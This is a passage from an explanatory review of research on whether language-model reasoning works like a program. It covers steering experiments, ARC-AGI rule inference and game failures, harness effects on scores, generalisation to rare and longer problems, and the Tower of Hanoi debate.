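| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of maths problems, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, while affecting 5% to 12% of their tokens. It closed 11% of the gap for distilled models and about 20% for QwQ. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. They concede that their method may be worse at finding the right vectors for distilled models.

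The choice of vector and its direction both mattered. For two of the models, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Adding a vector for a randomly chosen kind of sentence closed only 20% to 28%. Random vectors of the same size made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

However, the reasoning model still processes every line and determines when and how to steer the base model, and much of the skill may lie in those choices. If it detects a mistake in a calculation and steers the base model towards checking, detecting the mistake was the hard part. The experiment suggests that the base model can carry out a check when steered to do so at the right moment, but it doesn't show that the base model could identify that moment on its own.

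Part of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, while the 7-billion one scored 71.5%. A larger model should do better on such problems, so something else, such as the format of the answers, probably held it back. Steering closed 94% of the 32-billion model's gap on that set. On MATH-500 and a similar set, which are harder, steering closed between 49% and 60% of the gap for the two larger Open-Reasoner-Zero models.

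The result fits the claim that outcome rewards reweight what a base model can already do. It also fits Chollet's account, in which a reasoning model composes a new program from stored parts. If the parts are checking, backtracking and setting smaller goals, the model combines them by selecting when to use each one.

### When the text carries the calculation

The results of these experiments seem to conflict on whether a chain of thought is a program, but the tasks and training were different. A written value matters when the model can't get the next result without it. In a four-digit multiplication, the model has no other way to keep track of its partial products, so changing one usually changes the answer. When it multiplies by 1, it can copy the number from the question, so the digits it has written don't affect the answer.

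Training also affects whether the written reasoning is useful. A model trained on working from a different maze can't learn to find the path by reading that working, because it is unrelated to the path. The model has to find the path in its activations or while writing the path itself. A model trained on correct working can also use the working, and outcome rewards reinforce whichever source leads to more right answers.

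We would therefore expect edits to the written reasoning to affect the answer more when the model has more trouble solving the problem without it. A large model may not need written steps for a multiplication that Qwen-2.5-1.5B can do only by writing them out, so the same chain of thought could work like a program in the small model but have no effect on the large model's answer.

The models in these studies range from tiny networks made for one experiment to released models that the researchers didn't retrain.

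| Study | Models | How the researchers used them |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Fine-tuned for the experiment |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Transformers with 380 million weights | Trained from scratch for the experiment |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned for the experiment |
| Bogdan and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model | As released |
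| Yang and colleagues | Llama3-70B | As released |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J | As released |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Nine reasoning models and their base models | As released, with steering |

The clearest tests of written steps come from models made or fine-tuned for an experiment, because only those models wrote steps that a program could check. The evidence about symbolic mechanisms and heuristics comes from released models, but those models answered in a single token. None of the reasoning models in the table is close to DeepSeek-R1 in size.

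Researchers can't simply repeat these tests on the largest commercial models. Copying activations and adding vectors require access to a model's weights. Rewriting sentences in the chain of thought doesn't require the weights, but researchers would still need to see the whole chain and restart the model from any point in it.

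## Whether models find the intended rule in new puzzles

Most outside evidence about the largest commercial models comes from which puzzles they solve and how they fail. Their scores on ARC-AGI have risen quickly since 2025, but a right answer doesn't show which rule the model used. Two rules fit the bar puzzle, for example. Several groups have therefore asked models to state their rules, tested one rule on many grids, or inferred the rule from wrong answers.

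### Scores from 2025 to 2026

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported that an Anthropic model scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where o3 had scored under 3%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, rose even faster.

| Date | Model | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | under 3% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 90.4% |
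| March 2026 | Best model at release | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the harness, the software that passes a model its inputs, keeps its notes and runs its tools. The table gives results from ARC Prize's own harness, but Astra scored 99.9% with another one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with a special setup of the same kind. It also reports that the winner of that year's open competition scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

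### Stated rules and intended rules

A rule can fit every example without being the one the puzzle's designer had in mind. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the ARC format, with 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Three reasoning models had to give a rule in words along with each output grid.

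The team read the rules and sorted them into three groups: those the designers intended, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit. They did the same with rules that people had written in an earlier study.

In one puzzle, the solver must remove the highest and lowest objects. One person wrote "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote much the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong grid for the new input.

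In another puzzle, the answer is the middle colour of a strip. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often and return the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right answer. On a strip of 2, 5 and 8, both rules return 5. On a strip of 6, 3 and 9, the middle colour is 3, but Claude's rule returns 6.

The table shows the results at medium reasoning effort with Python available. "Other rule" means the stated rule was unintended or didn't fit the examples.

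| Model | Correct grids, puzzles as digits | Share of those with another rule | Correct grids, puzzles as images | Intended rule, puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People saw the puzzles as images and got 73.0% of the grids right. They gave an unintended rule for about 7% of their correct grids, and for another 19% their rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all the missing and unclear rules had been unintended, people would have used unintended rules almost as often as o3. That is unlikely, because people's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules did, and cells, rows and values much less often.

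The unintended rules are still programs: Gemini's "sort by size, then by colour number, and delete the first two", for example, is an exact procedure that fits the specification. So these results count against the claim that the models share people's concepts, but not against the claim that they search for programs. For a model that reads a grid as a list of digits, "the second smallest value" may be as simple as "the middle one". Nobody has tested whether people would take such shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colours.

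With images, by contrast, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so the score alone made them look worse at finding rules than they were.

The model states its rule in its answer, not its chain of thought, and could have written it to justify a grid it had found another way. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from the rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, but this doesn't show which came first. When each model attempted 48 of the puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same group all three times for only about 55% of them. A single run therefore doesn't establish how a model interprets a puzzle.

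### Ten grids for one rule

Testing a model on several inputs that follow the same rule can show that it inferred the wrong one, without anyone interpreting the model's words. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator that combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action into a new puzzle. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles for the same 16 concepts, each with three example pairs and ten test inputs.

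The best of the eight reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test inputs. It solved at least one of a puzzle's ten inputs for 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23.2%.

Qwen solved some but not all of the ten inputs for 70% of the puzzles. This result lies between two extremes. If Qwen had either found the right rule for a puzzle or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten inputs for about 63% of the puzzles and none for the rest. With a 63.5% chance of solving each input, regardless of the puzzle, it would have solved all ten for only about 1%. The counts don't show whether Qwen had a wrong rule that works on some inputs, had the right rule but made slips, or used a different rule on each attempt.

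Faulty puzzles probably explain little of this. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand, and at least one model solved all ten inputs for 68.9% of them.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen's activations just after it had read the third example. They compared puzzles that needed the same action, such as recolouring or moving an object, with puzzles that needed a different one. In one of the middle layers, the activations for puzzles with the same action were closer together in 73.4% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 71.6%. Qwen's activations therefore contain some information about the required action before it writes any reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know whether the model uses that information.

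A different approach is to ask for more than grids. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested each rule in five ways. The model had to:

- write the rule as a Python function
- judge which of five input-output pairs follow it
- invent a new pair
- repair a broken pair
- work back from an output to a possible input

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid for 84% to 89% of the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and two open-weight models did so for 63% and 73%. Depending on the model, the five models passed all five tests on 21% to 58% of these puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand.

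Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass five tests instead of one. A model that passed each test 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time. To find out whether the variety of tests mattered, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for one test run five times. So variety helped, but repetition alone would have exposed most of the failures.

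They also report that models often contradict rules they have written correctly. When a model's Python function was right but its answer to another test was wrong, the answer agreed with the function only 21.1% of the time. A wrong answer will usually disagree with a right function, but the low figure does show that most of these mistakes didn't come from applying a flawed rule consistently. Each test took place in a new conversation, though, so the model couldn't look at the function it had written, and most of the models were working at low reasoning effort.

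These results are consistent with models having to find the rule again each time and sometimes failing. A person who has understood the tallest-bar rule can use it the next day, but a model that works it out in its chain of thought loses it when the conversation ends, because its weights haven't changed.

### Errors that follow a rule

If a model only produced grids that resembled others it had seen, we might expect its mistakes to be a few scattered wrong cells. If it carried out the wrong procedure, its answer would be exactly the grid that procedure produces. In the bar puzzle, the rule "keep the leftmost bar" would give a grid with only the column of 5s, but no simple rule would give the column of 8s with one stray 3.

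LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, searched for such procedures behind 6,261 different wrong grids from people and 4,166 from two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

For each wrong grid, the analysis started with a correct program for the puzzle. A language model was given the wrong grid and proposed changes to a few lines of the program. Software then ran each changed program and kept it only if it produced exactly that wrong grid. This table covers the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

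| Solver | Correct on one attempt | Wrong answers that a changed program reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% |

The programs behind the mistakes were usually shorter than the correct ones, even after LeGris and colleagues allowed for their method's tendency to shorten programs. The effect was smallest for Qwen, at 11.9%, and largest for GPT-OSS at low effort, at 29.3%. With less reasoning, the model seems to use a simpler rule.

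The most common mistake, for both people and models, was to make the right kind of change based on the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the odd shape out should turn red and the rest blue. A program that turns the rightmost shape red reproduces people's most frequent wrong answer. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

LeGris and colleagues also ran each program on the examples. For Qwen, 40.0% of the reproduced errors came from rules that fitted some of the examples, and 6.7% from rules that fitted all of them. The answers in that 6.7% were arguably reasonable, because the examples allowed them. A check against the examples would have rejected the rules behind the other 93%, so either Qwen didn't check properly, or it had a better rule and misapplied it to the new grid. This weakens the claim that a chain of thought works as a search with a verifier, at least when it ends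 in a wrong answer.

A program that reproduces a wrong answer may not be the rule the solver followed. The language model that proposed the changes was given the wrong grid, so it could tailor a program to fit it. For a typical human error, the search found two different programs. The search also covered only programs similar to the correct one, so it would probably miss a rule like Gemini's sorting by colour number. About half of the errors remain unexplained.

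People and models also find different puzzles difficult. The rank correlation between people's success rates and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between two model settings. People and models can make similar-looking errors even though the processes behind them differ.

### Familiar puzzles

A model needs less search to find the intended rule if it has practised on similar puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour codes unprompted, which shows that it knew the format. The digit 6 does not itself suggest magenta, but ARC Prize quotes the phrase "Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" from the model's reasoning.

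This doesn't show that Gemini had seen the puzzle it was solving, or that knowing the code helped. A model could recognise the format and still have to work out the rule. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that the semi-private puzzles may also have leaked through earlier tests.

In a preliminary experiment alongside their ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues tested how much the familiar digits matter. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "@" for 3, and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each version of the public evaluation puzzles.

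| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

Both versions used the same rules, so a solver that understood them in terms of objects should have done equally well on each. GPT-5.2 lost about a sixth of its score on ARC-AGI-1 and a third on ARC-AGI-2. The team suspects that the model has overfitted to the digits. But rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read, perhaps because it splits them into tokens differently. Swapping the digits among themselves would distinguish between these explanations, since it would change which digit stands for which colour without introducing punctuation. GPT-5.2 kept most of its score, so the familiar colour code accounts for only part of its performance.

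Mondorf and colleagues saw a bigger drop when they changed the puzzles themselves. On average, the eight models they tested solved 54.4% of the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31.2% of the new version. But some of the new puzzles may be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for example, the count appears as stripes over the input instead of as a separate bar.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of what training on ARC data can achieve. The company trained a network of 75 million weights from scratch in about four hours on a single graphics chip. The network solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with two attempts at each. Given one example pair and a new input, it predicted the output cell by cell, without writing a chain of thought. Its training data included no ordinary text.

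The network's training data included the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers, along with recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged copies of those pairs. The network had therefore been trained on examples of each rule before the test, whereas a commercial model normally has to infer the rule from the prompt. To answer each puzzle, the software turned it several ways, discarded outputs that failed simple checks and ranked the rest.

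A high score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore doesn't require stating a rule in words or writing out a search. This makes such scores weaker evidence for Chollet's account, but it doesn't show that o3 or later models solved the puzzles in the same way as the network. The network scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, while Claude Opus 5 scored over 90%. The network may also have learned something like a program for each puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe training on a puzzle's own examples as a way to refine a program stored in the network's weights.

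Mondorf and colleagues got a similar result with a network of 18 million weights that they trained only on the examples from their new puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved 17.6% of the test inputs. With 24, it solved 77.4%, and it solved all ten inputs for 58.3% of the puzzles, far more than Qwen. A model trained on enough examples of a rule can therefore solve a puzzle without being able to infer the rule from three examples, which is the ability ARC should measure.

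A network can also solve some puzzles without training on any others. CompressARC, one of the prize-winning entries of 2025, starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. Its only prior knowledge is what its designers built into its structure. It has only 76,000 weights and, according to ARC Prize, solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

### New games taken for old ones

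The games in ARC-AGI-3 are harder to prepare for, and ARC Prize records every move. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Foundation staff wrote a winning strategy for each game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. A person then checked the findings.

The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 had identified the action that turned the container by its fourth step, and the one that poured or dipped paint by its sixth. It never combined the two to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%.

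The models also mistook new games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a falling-sand simulation or as Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle. It mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for Breakout. In other runs, games were mistaken for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. A slight visual resemblance was enough for a model to adopt a complete theory of the game and use its moves to test it.

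Models sometimes completed a level using a wrong rule, just as they can produce a correct grid with one. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

These runs illustrate what Chollet calls "memorize, fetch, apply". The model fetches the rules of Breakout because the screen looks like Breakout, even though it has what it needs to form a better theory. Both models failed to search, but in different ways. Opus settled on a theory too early and held on to it. In one game, GPT-5.5 named the right idea, mirrored movement, but moved on to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without acting on it.

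ARC Prize calls the first failure dominant but gives no counts. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official runs, so ARC Prize reran it in a mode that asked for more explicit descriptions. Asking a model what a game looks like may lead it to compare the game with known ones more often.

### Astra's notes

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model kept compact notes in its own notation. One note contained the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms in the game. Another recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it was facing. A third matched each operation to the place to click on the screen.

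ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language. It still has named variables with values and instructions in a fixed order, which are much of what a program needs. The shorthand describes the game in terms of the game's own mechanisms, whereas GPT-5.5 had described games in terms of Tetris or Breakout.

With the second harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level. ARC Prize found that a model that has understood a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even when they won.

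Astra used so few moves that blind trial and error in the game is very unlikely. It must have inferred a great deal from each move or already known a lot about such games. We can't tell which from the number of moves, because a model that had practised on many similar games would also need fewer. ARC Prize had published some of the games six months earlier, and its report on Astra doesn't discuss what OpenAI trained the model on.

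The notes also do not prove that Astra used them to choose its moves. A direct test would be to change a note, for instance by giving a mechanism the wrong length, and see whether the next moves change accordingly. Zhu and colleagues did this with the carries in a multiplication. The test does not require access to the weights, because the notes are ordinary text that the harness passes back to the model.

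The two reports also chose their examples differently, so we should compare them with care. ARC Prize looked for failures across 160 runs of the earlier models, but for Astra it picked out impressive examples and didn't report how often the notes were wrong. Some of the earlier failures may also have come from the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) returned to cd82, the game with the paint, where no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own settings.

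According to The Decoder, the official harness had been discarding Sol's reasoning after every action. Without its earlier reasoning, a model will find it hard to connect "this turns the container" with "this dips it in paint". If the earlier models lost their reasoning in the same way, that loss may partly explain the failure that ARC Prize describes as lacking a model of the game. It is a poorer explanation for mistaking ls20 for Breakout.

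### The two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI offers to any developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
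|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Models need to be compared on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

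The weights were the same in both columns, so the Provider Adapter can't have given Astra new skill at inferring rules. It let the model keep what it had already worked out. On games solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, probably because Astra didn't have to repeat that work after each move.

The strangest result is in the bottom row, where Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The setting probably controls only the hidden reasoning, so Astra could still have written out its thoughts in ordinary text between moves, and the Provider Adapter would have kept them. The score therefore doesn't show that the model recognised the games and didn't need to reason. With both harnesses, the runs set to "none" also cost more than those at maximum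 effort ($23,457 against $17,332 with the Provider Adapter), which doesn't suggest that the model was doing less work.

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" but only 17.5% with it set to "low". ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that low effort moved the model's thinking into hidden text that the harness discarded, while "none" left it in visible notes.

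Astra can't have reached 96.7% by trying moves at random, because extra actions lower the score sharply. If it had exceeded the human baseline by the same proportion on every level, it would have used only about 2% more actions. It must therefore have worked out the rules between moves, either in visible text or in its activations. If it wrote almost nothing between moves in those runs, it was recognising the rules or inferring them in its activations. Long notes would suggest the same written search as before, in a different place.

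## Whether the reasoning survives longer, rarer and reworded problems

Unfamiliar games test whether a model can find a rule. Researchers can also take a task whose rule the model already knows and lengthen it, use a rare version or write it in other symbols. A correct general procedure should still work. For example, the tallest-bar rule applies to fifty bars as well as to three, whether digits or letters stand for the colours. A model that completes familiar patterns should do worse as problems become less like its training data.

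But even someone who knows how to do long multiplication will probably slip somewhere when multiplying two 30-digit numbers by hand. A fall in accuracy on longer problems can therefore come from slips in a correct procedure or from having no procedure. To distinguish these two causes, we need to know how fast accuracy falls and what the wrong answers look like.

### Likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". A program that moves every letter back 13 places decodes an odd string of words as accurately as an ordinary sentence.

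In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave this task to o1-preview, the first version of OpenAI's o1. It decoded 92% of the messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. It was also less accurate when the right answer was less probable in tasks that involved reversing lists of words, decoding Pig Latin and swapping certain words with their neighbours. It tended to write more working when the right answer was improbable.

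o1's 47% accuracy on improbable sentences is evidence that it follows a procedure, because nobody could guess such a sentence from its cipher text. Its 92% accuracy on ordinary sentences shows that something besides the procedure also affected its answers. If o1 got one letter of an ordinary sentence wrong, its knowledge of English could correct the error, but in an odd sentence the same knowledge could replace a correct word with a likelier one. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this bias towards likely text could enter as the model writes its working, or as it chooses between possible lines of reasoning.

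They also compared common tasks with rare variants. For example, text on the web often uses a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places but rarely one that shifts them by 12. Earlier models did far worse on at least some of the rare variants, while o1 did about equally well on both kinds. It correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. But o1 did worse on rare variants when the tasks were harder, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. So o1 had procedures that carried over to rare tasks, but it used them less reliably on those tasks.

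### Two operations on strings of letters

McCoy and colleagues had to infer what was common in o1's training text. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) controlled the training data in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on strings of letters.

The problems used two operations. The alphabet shift moves every letter 13 places, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The position shift moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. The model applied two operations in turn, writing the intermediate string before the answer. It got every problem right when it had seen the combination in training. The table shows its results on new combinations.

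| Practised combinations | New combination | Correct working | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the new one | Position shift twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except the new one | Alphabet shift twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Alphabet, then position | Position, then alphabet | 0% | 100% |
| Position, then alphabet | Alphabet, then position | 0% | 100% |

When the problem called for two alphabet shifts, the models did the first correctly but then tended to do a position shift instead of the second, as in the most similar problems they had practised. This turns ABCD into NOPQ and then OPQN. The right answer is ABCD, because two shifts of 13 go once round the alphabet. In the last two rows, the models did the operations in the order they had practised, which gave the right answer only because the order doesn't affect the result.

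These errors are what we would expect from pattern completion. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and added or dropped letters so that their working matched the length seen in training. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of steps failed on problems with other numbers of steps. Inserting a stray token into the question hurt performance more than deleting or replacing one.

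Yet fine-tuning usually fixed the failures on new combinations once about 0.015% of the data showed the missing combination. If the data covered all 456,976 four-letter strings, that would be about 69 examples. That is too few to supply the answers for the other strings, so the models probably already had each operation in a general form and only had to learn that it could occur in a new place.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on the error a model makes on new problems:

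test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the training and test problems differ. For four-letter training strings and five-letter test strings, Δ is 1. The bound then limits the test error only to 2B plus a further amount, which is true of any model because no error exceeds B. The bound is therefore compatible with failure on problems very different from the training ones, but doesn't predict it.

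The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights and learned by imitation, without outcome rewards. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of data. The results show how readily imitation produces narrow habits, but they are weaker evidence about a reasoning model that has practised many tasks of varying length.

### Extending, combining and replacing a method

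*OMEGA* examines the same question in mathematics, using three tests of whether models can apply trained skills to new problems. The exploratory test gives harder problems of a familiar type, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided polygon after training on eight-sided ones. The compositional test requires models to combine two skills they learned separately, which they mostly failed to do. The transformative test gives problems that look like the training problems but require a different method.

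In one transformative example, the model first learns to count, case by case, the words that can be spelled with a limited supply of letters. In the test, it must find the number of n-letter words that can be spelled with three letters and n − 1 copies of each. Listing cases becomes impractical as n grows. It is quicker to start with the 3ⁿ words possible with unlimited copies and subtract the three that repeat one letter n times, since only those need more copies than are available. The answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

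In the paper, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each test. For the exploratory test, it was trained on the two easiest levels and tested on the third.

| Exploratory test | Gain on trained levels | Gain on the harder level |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 61 points | 53 points |
| Geometry | 31 points | 8 points |

The logic result suggests that the model learned something that works beyond the training range, but this generalisation was limited. On greatest common divisors, the model stayed at 3% on level 5 even after training on levels 1 to 4.

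Accuracy on transformative problems stayed near zero in most settings. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the practised method could still solve. On matrix-rank problems, the untrained model got 70% of the transformative ones right, and training lowered this by 30 points. Outcome rewards had strengthened the practised method even where it didn't fit. The model is small and its training was narrow, so larger models with broader training may do better.

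*OMEGA* also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini without further training. Accuracy started near 100% and fell towards zero as problems got harder. Another model labelled each line of R1's working in its wrong answers on matrix rank. Calculation fell from about 65% of the text at difficulty level 1 to under 40% at level 7, and guesses about the answer made up much of the difference. R1's remaining calculations were more accurate at the higher levels. This suggests that R1 failed partly because it increasingly abandoned the calculation, which a program wouldn't do, and not only because it made more slips in a longer one.

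### The number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is the best-known test of long problems. One of its four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with n discs stacked on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

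The player must move the n − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the smaller discs back on top of it. The smallest number of moves, M(n), is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. The last two columns show how often a solver that knew the method perfectly would finish without an error if it slipped at random on 1% or 0.1% of moves.

| Discs | Moves | Flawless with 1% slips | Flawless with 0.1% slips |
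|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

In the Tower of Hanoi, each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so even if a solver uses the right method and makes errors at a constant rate per move, its accuracy appears to collapse within a few discs.

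Shojaee and colleagues asked models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini for the complete list of moves that solves the Tower of Hanoi, with 25 attempts at each size. All the models did well on small towers and began to fail at seven or eight discs. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. The researchers concluded that the models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

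The paper's own figures for R1 allow a milder reading, that the model makes errors at a small, constant rate per move. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles and collapsed at nine. Eight discs take 255 moves, so an 18.2% success rate corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, a solver would succeed 43% of the time with seven discs and 3% with nine, and 25 attempts at nine discs would often all fail.

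Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused R1's failures by making it always choose its most likely token. R1 then failed at eight discs instead of nine. This rules out sampling as the main cause, but R1 could still have made slips, because the token a network computes as most likely can be wrong.

Two other findings are harder to explain by slips. With eight discs, the first errors came at around move 40. At R1's implied slip rate, the first error in a failed attempt would come at about move 93 on average, although the figure of 40 isn't specific to R1. Claude also made its first error before move 50 with twelve discs but after move 100 with ten. In a single attempt this could be chance. A consistent difference would mean that the size of the tower affects the opening moves, as we might expect if Claude had seen fewer large towers in training.

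Giving the models the algorithm didn't help either, on Tower of Hanoi or on Checker Jumping, in which two rows of counters swap places. Shojaee and colleagues find this surprising, since following a method should be easier than finding one. But if a model already knows the method and fails because it makes mistakes carrying it out, the instructions wouldn't help. This explanation fits Tower of Hanoi better than Checker Jumping, which is less well known. Models also failed on a Checker Jumping puzzle with four counters of each colour, which takes only 24 moves.

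### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. On length, Lawsen argued that models can't or won't write so many moves. At roughly ten tokens per move, twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, but the models were limited to 64,000. Lawsen also quoted a model that stopped with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

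The token limit can't explain failure at eight discs, where the final list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this in a corrected version and argues that models stop early by choice. Some do, but stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move at step 40. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers above twelve discs from their revised paper, and the collapse remained. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached that limit, and the paper concludes that length limits weren't the main cause of failure.

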